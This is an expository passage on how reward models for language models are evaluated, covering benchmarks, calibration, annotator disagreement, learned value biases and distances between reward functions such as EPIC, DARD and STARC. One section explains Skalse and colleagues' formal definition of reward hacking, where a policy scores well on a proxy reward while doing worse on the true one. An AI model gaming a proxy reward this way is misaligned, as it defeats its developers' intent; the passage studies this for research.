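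If a second model makes all of the first model's errors and at least one more, the first has the smaller weighted total under any positive weights. But if a model makes an error that the other doesn't, a large enough weight on that error puts the model making it further from the target. Ranking by containment therefore places one model closer to the target than another exactly when every choice of positive weights does.

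In larger tests, it covers very few. If one model made 10 errors and another made 20 on the same 100 pairs, and their errors were independent, the chance that the second model made all 10 of the first model's errors would be about one in a hundred million. The errors of real reward models overlap more than independent errors would.

The example avoids the Tichý-Miller result because it counts only three comparisons. The problem returns if we count every logical combination of them. The better ranking, b > a > c, implies the false statement "b beats a, and a beats c", which does not follow from the worse ranking, b > c > a. The worse ranking implies "if b beats a, then c beats a", which does not follow from the better one. This statement is true because b does not beat a in the target ranking. Neither ranking is therefore closer to the target by Popper's definition.

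Counting these statements doesn't help, just as it didn't for the weather forecasts. Every wrong ranking, even the complete reversal, c > b > a, implies 16 true statements and 16 false ones.

Reward models thus avoid the collapse only because we restrict what counts as an error, much as Schurz and Weingartner did for theories by counting only relevant elements. The restriction is easier to justify for reward models because people compare answers two at a time, and developers train and test the models on those comparisons.

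### Choosing pairs, weights and test sets

One can also describe a ranking by listing which answer is in first, second and third place, which gives exactly the same information as the comparisons. By this count, the complete reversal, c > b > a, has only two errors, because b is still in second place. The ranking b > c > a has three, because every answer is in the wrong place. The reversal is the worse of the two when errors are counted by pairs. Containment changes direction as well, since the reversal's wrong pairs include all those of b > c > a, but its wrong places are only some of those of b > c > a. This is the same framework dependence as in Miller's weather example.

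A developer can often choose based on the intended use, much as Zwart and Franssen suggested for theories. If only the top answer matters, a > c > b is as good as the target ranking, but b > a > c is not.

In practice, choosing a framework mostly means choosing a test set. Nobody can check every pair of possible answers, so a test set contains only some of them, and including more pairs of one kind gives that kind more weight. Suppose one reward model gets 95% of chat comparisons and 70% of mathematics comparisons right, and another gets 85% of both. The first model scores higher on a test that is 80% chat and 20% mathematics (90% to 85%), but lower on a test split evenly between the two (82.5% to 85%).

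*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) measured this effect for language models in general. Changing how questions were selected shifted a model's accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points in English and 5 in Korean, and changed which model scored higher in some comparisons. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on new, harder material, and the average score was about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. An accuracy of 75% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

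Another approach is to test reward models on cases where they disagree. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) compares ten reward models this way. For every two models, it searches 5,000 candidates for those with the largest difference between the models' normalised scores, and a separate judge then decides which model is right. This saves effort, since a case on which two models agree cannot show which is better. But the ranking depends only on disputed cases, which may be rare in actual use.

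### Does predictive success show what a model has learned?

Readers can inspect a logical theory's claims directly, whereas what a reward model has learned is spread over millions or billions of parameters, and developers usually see only its scores. A model that predicts people's choices well may have learned their reasons, or only features that correlate with those reasons.

Philosophers of science have a similar dispute about successful theories. In 1975, Hilary Putnam put forward the no-miracles argument, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. Some philosophers extend the argument to machine learning, replacing approximate truth with accurate representation. A prominent example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. In an international competition, its median error for the protein's backbone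 was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), against 2.8 for the runner-up. This accuracy would be hard to explain if the system systematically misrepresented how proteins fold. These philosophers claim only that anyone who accepts the no-miracles argument for scientific theories should also accept it for such systems.

The argument is weaker the more often a system can succeed without representing its subject accurately. Suppose a quarter of all reward models have learned the reasons for people's choices, and 90% of these pass a test. If 10% of the others also pass, then 75% of the models that pass have learned the reasons. If half of the others pass by relying on features such as length or format, the share falls to 37.5%. The tests with swapped answer formats in *reWordBench* show that such shortcuts can account for a good part of a high score.

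*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a network that was trained on the orbits of planets and learned to predict their paths accurately. The researchers then trained it further on a small number of examples of the forces acting on the planets, to test whether the forces it predicted would follow Newton's law of gravitation. They followed a nonsensical law instead. The network may have represented the shapes of orbits accurately, but its success at predicting paths did not show that it had learned what causes them.

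Scorzato gives a general reason to expect such cases. Infinitely many models fit any given set of data, and their predictions can differ on everything else. A network's predictions therefore depend on its design as well as its data, and perhaps also on its initial state. Most reward models start as pretrained language models, which have already learned from far more text than any preference dataset contains.

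### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, compared reward models on a question that preference data hardly settle. They selected ten open models that ranked high on RewardBench, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on versions of Meta's Llama 3. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol, and Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 of them and Llama's about 128,000. Even two models from the same developer differed. The one built on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest, and the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest.

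To compare the reward models with people, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two items (things, people or concepts) they rank higher. About 12,500 users had made 1.8 million comparisons of some 7,500 items. The researchers scored the same items with the reward models, using a prompt that also allowed longer answers. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

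The average τ was 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking (range 0.22 to 0.39) and 0.55 between two reward models. If we ignore ties, these averages mean that a reward model ordered about 65% of pairs as the website's users did, and two reward models agreed on about 78%. Reward models may share the same errors, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are close to human preferences.

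These figures probably understate how well the models match their intended target. The website's users are volunteers who may not be representative, they see pictures, and they answer a different question from the annotators who judge chat responses. Still, some of the differences are hard to defend. Humans ranked the item "Black people" around 200th, while its average rank across the models was 6,591. Christian and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of training against harmful content, since rejected answers often name minority groups.

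Other patterns seem to have little to do with human preferences. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the worst. This could be partly because positive words are more common in English, so the researchers controlled for how positive each word was. The effect remained statistically significant in two of the ten models for the "best" prompt, five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". A likely source is the pretrained language model, which has learned how often words occur.

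### Values inherited from pretrained models

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) later investigated the contrast between "love" and "freedom" more systematically. The study used a psychology dictionary that separates agency words, such as "success" and "ability", which concern individual goals, from communion words, such as "family" and "friendship", which concern relationships. Ten leading reward models scored these words as answers to 54 prompts, half of which asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

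When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it was about the worst thing, this pattern reversed. The reversal makes it unlikely that each family just gives certain words high scores whatever the question. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. They also affected the top of the rankings, which matters most when a policy is trained to produce high-scoring answers. On average, the Gemma group's ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words. For the Llama group, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3.

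The language models that the reward models started from already showed the same contrast. For the prompt about the greatest thing ever, the researchers compared the probabilities that Llama and Gemma models gave to each possible answer. In all 21 comparisons, which covered models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the Llama model gave relatively more probability to "Freedom" and the Gemma model to "Love".

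The developers' training data or methods could also have played a part. To test this, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma model, using the same settings and preference data for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. They repeated the experiment with another data set in sizes from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. More data reduced the gap, but it took around 100,000 comparisons to largely remove it.

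That number may not apply to other models or other values. A reward model built on Qwen, a Chinese language model, favoured communion words even more than the Gemma one, and the gap between it and the others remained after more than 100,000 comparisons. Two reward models from another developer, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed clearly after more than 630,000. The method used to train these two deliberately preserves some of the original language model's abilities and may also preserve its values.

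The study measures how much reward models differ from each other, not from people, and it covers mostly one-word answers. Neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer to the prompt. But if two reward models rank the same answers differently, at most one of them can match the target ranking exactly. In the controlled experiment, both models had learned from the same comparisons, so the preference data could not have caused the difference.

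## How well do reward models predict which answer people prefer?

Developers usually test a reward model on pairs of answers in which someone has already marked the better one. They score both answers and check whether the better one gets the higher score. The test is easy to run and anyone can repeat it, but how to interpret the result depends on the measure used and where the labels came from.

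### Accuracy, log loss and calibration

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. Over n pairs it is

accuracy = (1/n) · (number of pairs with r(chosen) > r(rejected)),

and random guessing gives 50%. Accuracy ignores the size of the gap, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 10.

Log loss takes the gap into account. It is the average of −log of the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. This is the same formula as the training loss, but computed on pairs that the model did not see in training.

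Suppose models A and B each order 80 of 100 pairs correctly. A always gives a probability of 80% to the answer it ranks higher, and B always gives 99%. Their accuracy is the same, but A's log loss is 0.50 and B's is 0.93. B's loss is worse than the 0.69 that a model would get by giving every answer 50%.

A and B differ in calibration. A model is calibrated if people choose an answer 80% of the time when the model predicts 80%, and likewise for every other prediction. A is calibrated and B is overconfident. Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful, since a model that predicts 50% for every pair can be perfectly calibrated. B's overconfidence is easy to correct, because dividing all its scores by 3.3 turns 99% into 80% and leaves every ranking unchanged. A poor log loss can therefore come from bad ordering or just from a bad scale.

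A reward model's uncertainty estimates are useful if it makes more errors on the pairs where its uncertainty is higher. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diffusion Reward Models*, using a model that produces 32 scores for each answer. A wider spread of scores indicates more uncertainty. On one benchmark's helpfulness comparisons, the model ordered 80.8% of pairs correctly. When the researchers dropped the most uncertain 30% of pairs, accuracy on the rest rose to 88.1%. Accuracy on the dropped pairs must therefore have been about 64%, so those would be the right ones to send to a person.

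Rank correlation measures how closely a reward model's ranking of more than two answers matches people's ranking. For answers to a single prompt, it adds little to pairwise accuracy, because without ties Kendall's τ is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one. Correlations across prompts are harder to interpret because training compares answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 points to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change which of those answers the model predicts people will prefer, but it can change the correlation considerably. In a test of choosing the best of 32 answers, *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) found that pairwise accuracy tracked regret more closely than correlation did.

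### The ceiling set by disagreement

Even a perfect model of a population's preferences will get some people's choices wrong. Suppose 90% of people prefer the same answer on half of the test pairs, and 60% do on the other half. If each label comes from one randomly chosen person, a model that always predicts the majority's choice will match 90% of labels on the first half and 60% on the second, or 75% overall. No model can be expected to do better on new labels from these people. The lowest expected log loss is 0.50, which a model reaches by predicting every share exactly.

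An accuracy of 72% would be nearly perfect here because people disagree about which answer is better, but it would be poor if they were unanimous. Developers can remove the ceiling that this disagreement puts on accuracy by collecting many labels per pair and testing against the majority choice. A wrong prediction then lowers the model's score by the same amount whether people split 51 to 49 or all agreed.

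Researchers more often report how frequently two annotators agree, which is not the same as the ceiling. In the example, two randomly chosen people agree on 82% of the first half and 52% of the second, an average of 67%. For hh-rlhf, a data set of comparisons that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants, Wang and colleagues cite agreement of only about 63%. If the annotators are interchangeable, the ceiling is between 63% and 75.5%. It would be 63% if people were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the others, and 75.5% if the majority were the same size on every pair.

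The ceiling also depends on what annotators are asked. In MultiPref, a data set with several judgements per pair of answers, Wang and colleagues found that annotators took opposite sides on 45.6% of pairs when asked which answer was better overall, but their judgements of harmlessness were fully consistent on 87.1%.

### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, so any score on it depends partly on chance. The standard error of an accuracy a measured on n independent pairs is √(a(1 − a)/n). For an accuracy of 75% on 1,000 pairs, it is about 1.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 72% to 78%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many pairs.

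When two models are tested on the same pairs of answers, comparing their separate error ranges wastes information. Only the pairs that exactly one model gets right help show which model is better. Suppose one model scores 77% and the other 75% on 1,000 pairs, a lead of 20 pairs. If exactly one model is right on 40 pairs, the split is 30 to 10, which would be very unlikely if the models were equally good. If exactly one is right on 300 pairs, the split is 160 to 140, which could easily be chance. Leaderboards usually print only the totals, which are the same in both cases.

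### How the main benchmarks are built

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published *RewardBench*, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, in March 2024. Its four categories are ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Each item consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one, often with a subtle but verifiable reason for the choice, such as a bug or a false statement in the rejected answer.

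Scores on RewardBench soon rose above 90%, and the benchmark no longer distinguished good models from better ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 open reward models on RewardBench and seven newer tests. As RewardBench scores climbed from about 80% to over 90%, results on the other tests improved in some cases and fell or stayed the same in others. Sixteen of the top 20 models shared a base model or had very similar training data. Some of that data overlapped with the test. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that the second release of one popular training set left out 4,957 pairs because they matched RewardBench prompts.

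Benchmark builders often took the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could do well by recognising the strong model's style. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) avoided this for most prompts by generating both answers with GPT-4o and making sure that one contained an error. In one example, the correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model gave the correct answer 4.48, the wrong answer 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

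RM-Bench presents every answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. Each version of the right answer is compared with each version of the wrong one, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Easy" accuracy covers the three comparisons in which the right answer has the more elaborate style, "normal" the three with equal styles, and "hard" the three in which the wrong answer is more elaborate. The best model in the 2024 tests scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

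Averaging accuracy over the three difficulty levels can hide most of a change. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce such biases by changing a reward model's training data. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 52.6% on hard comparisons but fell from 87.6% to 82.0% on easy ones, so the average rose only from 66.9% to 68.6%. The number of comparisons also overstates the amount of independent data. *RM-OPD* (2026) counts 4,761 mathematics comparisons in RM-Bench, but they come from 529 prompts. The nine comparisons for each prompt involve the same mistake, so the sampling error is larger than it would be for 4,761 independent pairs.

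RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues' harder successor to RewardBench, has 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unpublished questions that people asked chatbots, so models are less likely to have trained on them. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Having three wrong answers instead of one lowers scores even if the model's judgement is no worse. A model that succeeds on 84% of these prompts orders between 84% and 95% of the right-wrong pairs correctly, depending on how many wrong answers score higher than the right one when it fails.

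The benchmark covers six domains:

| Domain | Prompts | What separates right from wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | two language models agree on whether the answer is accurate |
| Precise instructions | 160 | a program checks a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Mathematics | 183 | majority voting over solutions, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | rubrics for when to comply or refuse, then a manual check |
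| Focus | 495 | wrong answers respond to a slightly altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | manual checks of questions with several right answers |

The Ties domain tests how reward models score questions with several correct answers, which ordinary accuracy does not measure. For example, "red" and "green" are both correct answers when a model is asked to name a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score all the correct answers above all the wrong ones, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should exceed the spread among the correct ones. Otherwise training would push a policy towards one particular colour more strongly than towards being correct.

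The total is an unweighted average of the six domain scores. Because the precise-instructions domain has fewer prompts, each one counts as much as three factuality prompts.

### Leading scores, and what they measure

Two systems published in 2026 score about 85% on RewardBench 2. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines a rubric, an overall judgement by a language model and small programs that check explicit constraints, and reaches 85.1% on RewardBench 2 and 91.1% on RM-Bench. In *Skill-RM*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) let a language model look up rubrics and run checks as needed, and report 85.0% and 91.5% on the same two benchmarks. Their RewardBench 2 score rises to 86.0% with extra material for individual test items, such as reference answers. In 2025, an experimental model by Liu, Zeng and colleagues had already reached 86.5% and 96.0%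 with only 8 billion parameters and a single score per answer.

A RewardBench 2 total near 85% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so these totals are too close to rank the systems. Systems with similar totals can also differ widely in individual categories. The system with rubrics and programs scores higher on mathematics than the standard version of the 8-billion-parameter model, which has a total of 84.1% (88.1% against 77.6%), but much lower on focus (82.7% against 98.4%), so neither is closer to human preferences by containment.

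These benchmarks mostly measure whether a reward model recognises correct answers. Malik and colleagues chose this approach because they wanted to test particular skills and because human preferences are subjective. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), another benchmark, tests correctness and agreement with real people's choices separately, so the two can be compared. The following scores come from Wang and colleagues and from Liu, Zeng and colleagues.

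| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | PPE, correctness | PPE, people's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B, experimental) | 86.5 | 96.0 | 87.2 | 79.8 |
| QRM-Gemma-2 (27B) | 76.7 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 52.3 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1 (70B) | 76.5 | 75.4 | 64.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 64.9 | 73.1 | 67.1 | 67.7 |

The Skywork model scores highest on every test, so recognising correct answers and predicting people's choices are related. But QRM-Gemma-2 beats GPT-4o by almost 12 points on RewardBench 2, yet barely does better than chance at predicting people's choices, where it trails GPT-4o by more than 15 points. Choosing between these two models by RewardBench 2 alone would therefore give the worse predictor of people's choices. Without knowing how much the voters disagreed, it is hard to tell whether the Skywork model's 79.8% is close to the highest possible score or well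 below it.

An experiment by Liu, Zeng and colleagues suggests that a reward model's benchmark scores depend on how carefully annotators check the answers. They added newly labelled comparisons to a reward model's training data. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, the model's average benchmark score rose by 0.4 points. It rose by 3.2 points when annotators also had detailed guidelines, searched the web for facts and had code executed. The labels behind the larger gain reflect considered judgements rather than first impressions. Most developers probably want reward models to predict considered judgements, but these are different from the choices people make when they read two answers unaided.

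*DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models directly on people's choices, leaving out ties. A public model predicted the preferred answer in 57% of 195 coding comparisons and 71% of 120 mathematical ones, and a proprietary model did so in 74% and 88%. These figures have standard errors of about 3 to 4 points, much smaller than the 17-point gaps between the models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested predictions of individual users' preferences rather than those of people in general, and the best model scored below 76%.

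### Which features earn a high score?

Accuracy doesn't show why a reward model makes errors. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) tried to find out what a reward model had learned from hh-rlhf, a data set of 160,800 pairs of answers. It compared two versions of an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The earlier version was trained on three other data sets, on tasks such as summarising, and the later one was trained on those and hh-rlhf.

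Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label each text for the two intended targets, helpfulness and harmlessness, and for 17 other features, including eloquence and positive tone. They then used a regression to estimate each feature's "imprint", the number of points it added to the score when the prompt and the other features were held constant. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier version to 2.09 in the later one, on a scale that runs from about −8.5 to 6.2, while that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training moved the model in the intended direction, though eloquence still raised the score. The estimates depend on GPT-4 Turbo's labels, some of which changed when another language model did the labelling.

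The second measure, alignment resistance, is the share of pairs on which the reward model scores the rejected answer higher, or one minus its accuracy on the training labels. The earlier and later versions of the model both ordered 48% of pairs correctly, and training corrected another 26%. Both got 18% wrong, and on the remaining 8% only the earlier version was right. The later version's resistance is therefore 18% + 8% = 26%. The paper calculates this figure over the whole data set, although the abstract describes it as occurring where language models disagreed with the human labels, which could suggest that it covers only those pairs.

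A resistance of 26% on the model's own training data corresponds to an accuracy of 74%, which is near the top of the range for the ceiling that 63% agreement implies. The comparison is imperfect because a model can memorise training labels and so exceed a ceiling that applies to new ones. Still, some of the resistance probably comes from the labels. GPT-4 Turbo found the two answers equally good on 73% of pairs. When it did prefer one, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that both versions ordered correctly, but on only 34% of those that both got wrong. Revel and colleagues also read some pairs themselves and often could not tell the answers apart. But GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model are both language models, so they could share a view of helpfulness that the annotators did not hold.

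To test robustness, the researchers had another language model reword 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. Accuracy fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they examined, only changes in positive tone had a statistically significant effect. When the rewording made a chosen answer less positive, the odds that the reward model would now rank the pair incorrectly rose by 13%.

### The prompts and answers behind a score

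RM-Bench shows how much a reward model's score depends on the style of the answers it compares. The benchmark's easy and hard comparisons use the same prompts and factual errors and differ only in the answers' length and formatting, yet the best model of 2024 scored 89.0% on the easy comparisons and 46.6% on the hard ones. Which score is closer to the model's accuracy in actual use depends on whether wrong answers there tend to be short and plain, as in the easy comparisons, or long and polished, as in the hard ones.

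A change of task can matter just as much. Chen and colleagues also report results on IF-RewardBench, where a model ranks answers by how well they follow instructions. The standard Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which scores 84.1% on RewardBench 2, has an average Kendall's τ of only 0.13 on IF-RewardBench. Ignoring ties, it orders about 57% of pairs correctly. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose language model, reaches 0.51, or about 76% of pairs.

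When a language model acts as a judge, its score also depends on its instructions. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B scored 81.1% on RewardBench 2 with ordinary instructions, 77.7% when they pasted a collection of rubrics and other guidance into the prompt, and 85.0% when the model could look up the same kind of guidance as needed.

In VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, Lambert advises users to evaluate models on the "dimensions that matter most to them" instead of relying on one general score. This is easiest for someone filtering a fixed collection of answers, who can test the reward model on a random sample of that collection. It is harder for someone training a policy, because the policy produces new answers during training and the reward model influences what they look like. Malik and colleagues took their test answers from 20 existing language models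 and some human writers, so a reward model's accuracy on those answers may not carry over to the new policy's answers.

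## How is the distance between two reward functions measured?

A reward model that is accurate on a test set may be less accurate on a new policy's answers, so several research groups have tried to compare entire reward functions, using a distance that is small only if the two functions would lead to similar behaviour. Measuring this distance requires the true reward in numerical form, so the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends such distances for data sets that contain true rewards. Human preferences don't come in this form, but the distances still define exactly what it means for one reward function to be close to another.

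### Why ordinary distance fails

Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences, doesn't show whether two reward functions rank policies the same way. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with true scores of 0, 1 and 10. Multiplying these by 100 gives 0, 100 and 1,000, which leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged, but the Euclidean distance between the two sets of scores is about 995. Multiplying the original scores by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two reward functions that rank all policies in opposite orders, but the distance between them is only about 0.02.

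A distance between reward functions should not depend on changes that leave the policy ordering intact. Some of these changes arise only in tasks with several steps, such as controlling a robot. Such a task is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, in which an agent in state s takes action a and moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a. The reward R(s, a, s′) can depend on all three. A reward that arrives t steps later counts γ^t times as much, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a policy's value J is the expected sum of its discounted rewards. A chatbot that answers a single prompt is the special case with one step.

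### Three changes that preserve the policy ordering

The simplest of these changes is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number.

Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a delivery robot works in a building where the hall has a potential of 10 and every other room has a potential of 0. The robot gains 9 points when it enters the hall and loses 10 when it leaves. If it leaves one step later, discounting reduces the loss to 9 points, so the visit brings no net gain. Over a whole route, these gains and losses cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which no policy can change. Developers often add shaping terms because small rewards along the way can speed up learning.

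Redistribution over next states changes the reward for individual outcomes of an action but keeps the action's expected reward the same. Suppose the robot throws a parcel at a bin and hits it half the time. A reward of 10 for a hit and 0 for a miss has the same expected value as a reward of 5 for either outcome. This equivalence depends on the environment. If the robot hits the bin 80% of the time, the expected rewards are 8 and 5. Redistribution can also assign any reward to transitions that cannot happen, because those rewards do not affect a policy.

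Two reward functions rank all policies identically in a given environment if and only if some combination of these three changes turns one into the other. Skalse and colleagues build *STARC*, their method for comparing reward functions, on this result.

For language models, the counterpart to shaping is adding the same number to the scores of all answers to a prompt. *Poolwise* (2026) points out that this leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged. It also shifts every policy's value by the same amount, because a policy doesn't choose its prompts. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons can therefore differ by a large and arbitrary amount on each prompt and still rank all policies the same way.

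### Why perfect agreement is too much to ask

Before measuring how far apart two reward functions are, one could ask for less than an identical policy ordering. Perhaps a learned reward could leave out some details and still never point in the wrong direction. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, examined this possibility. They call a true reward and a proxy, the reward that a developer actually uses, "hackable" if there are two policies π and π′ such that

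J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′).

A pair of proxy and true reward functions is unhackable if no change of policy that increases the proxy reward decreases the true reward. The definition allows two policies to score equally under one reward function and differently under the other.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward gives 1 point for each room, while the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen. If the robot either cleans or skips each room, there are eight policies, and the two rewards never rank any two of them in strictly opposite orders. They can do so if the robot may also clean a room with some probability. Cleaning only the attic is worth 1 under both rewards. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic 90% of the time is worth 1.9 under the true reward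 but 0.9 under the proxy, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Their theorem generalises this to any set of policies that contains an open set. If a pair of rewards is unhackable on such a set, either both rewards rank its policies in the same order or at least one reward is trivial, meaning it gives all of them the same value. Roughly, a set contains an open set if it includes some policy and every other policy with close enough action probabilities. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step.

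The reason is easiest to see for policies that may flip a coin at the start and then follow one of two plans. If the true reward and the proxy are both non-trivial and never strictly disagree, some policy is best under both, and some policy is worst under both. Mixing these two policies half and half gives a value halfway between worst and best on both scales. Suppose another policy lies 60% of the way up the true scale but 40% of the way up the proxy scale. It is better than the mixture under the true reward and worse under the proxy, so the two rewards disagree. The same argument works for any gap between the two percentages if the coin's odds are adjusted. Rewards that never disagree must therefore place every policy at the same percentage on both scales, which means they rank all policies identically. The result also holds for policies that cannot remember an initial coin flip, but it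 needs a different, geometric proof.

The theorem still applies when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, because both sets contain an open set. It does not cover finite sets of policies, such as the robot's eight plans. For these, the paper proves that every reward function forms a non-trivial, unhackable pair with another that ranks the policies differently, as long as the policies don't all behave alike.

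A learned reward model almost never reproduces the true policy ordering exactly, so it is almost always hackable. The definition therefore puts an excellent model and a terrible one in the same category, much as Popper's definition of closeness to the truth could not rank any false theory above another. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. A hackable reward does not always lead to hacking, and some disagreements involve behaviour that training is unlikely to find. They suggest counting only disagreements that reduce true reward by more than some amount ε. The question is then how much a disagreement can reduce true reward, which is a matter of degree.

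### EPIC: remove shaping, then correlate

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), the first distance that ignores harmless changes and does not require training a policy. They object to judging a reward by the policy it produces because the policy may do well even when the reward is wrong. Suppose a user prefers A to B to C, but the learned reward ranks A above C above B. The agent still goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least preferred option.

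EPIC first replaces each reward function by a standard representative of all the functions that differ from it only by shaping. This step is called canonicalisation:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, drawn independently from distributions that the researcher chooses. The three added terms use the average reward for leaving s′, the average reward for leaving s, and the overall average. Raising the potential of s lowers R(s, a, s′), but it also lowers the average reward for leaving s, which the formula subtracts, so the two effects cancel. The potential of s′ cancels in a similar way.

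The second step compares the canonical rewards over a chosen sample of transitions, using their Pearson correlation ρ:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

Correlation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so it also removes differences in scale. The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the regret of optimising the wrong reward. The true value lost by the policy that is optimal for the learned reward is at most

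16K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the true rewards and K depends on how well the sample covers the transitions that the optimal policies make. The bound holds even in environments that the researcher has not seen, but it can be very loose. In an environment with 32 states and 4 actions, sampling all transitions equally guarantees only that K is at most 32 × 32 × 4 = 4,096. With that value, 16K is more than 65,000, so the distance would have to be tiny before the bound ruled anything out.

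### DARD: avoid impossible transitions

EPIC averages over transitions between all pairs of states, including transitions that cannot occur. This makes the distance independent of how the environment works, which is useful if the environment might change. But Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) argue in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that including impossible transitions causes problems for learned rewards. For example, a home robot never teleports across a room during training, so the learned reward for that transition is likely to be arbitrary, yet it still affects the EPIC distance.

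Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to choose more plausible transitions:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

In DARD, S′ is instead a state the agent could actually reach from s, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. The rest of the calculation is the same as for EPIC. For learned rewards, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did in two simulated tasks, one with several moving agents and one with a robotic arm.

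The last term still pairs states that may not follow one another. Skalse and colleagues give an example in which three states follow each other in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. Two reward functions give 0 for every possible transition but differ on the impossible ones. Every policy therefore has a value of 0 under both rewards, yet the DARD distance between them is greater than zero. Wulfe and colleagues also did not prove a bound on regret.

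### STARC: canonicalise, normalise, measure

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances rather than a single one. Each member has three parts.

Canonicalisation removes both shaping and redistribution. A simple way to do this is to choose any fixed reference policy, such as taking random actions, and calculate

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)].

Here S′ is the next state, drawn from the environment's transition probabilities, and V(s) is the value of starting in s and following the reference policy. The result is how much better or worse it is to take action a once and then follow the reference policy than to follow it from the start. Averaging over S′ removes redistribution, and the V terms remove shaping, because shaping with a potential Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s).

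Normalisation divides the canonical reward by its size, which removes differences in scale:

s(R) = c(R) / n(c(R)).

Here n can be any norm, a standard measure of a vector's size, such as the sum of absolute values (L1), the Euclidean length (L2) or the largest absolute value (the max norm). It can also be the difference in value between the best and worst policies. A canonical reward that is zero everywhere stays as it is.

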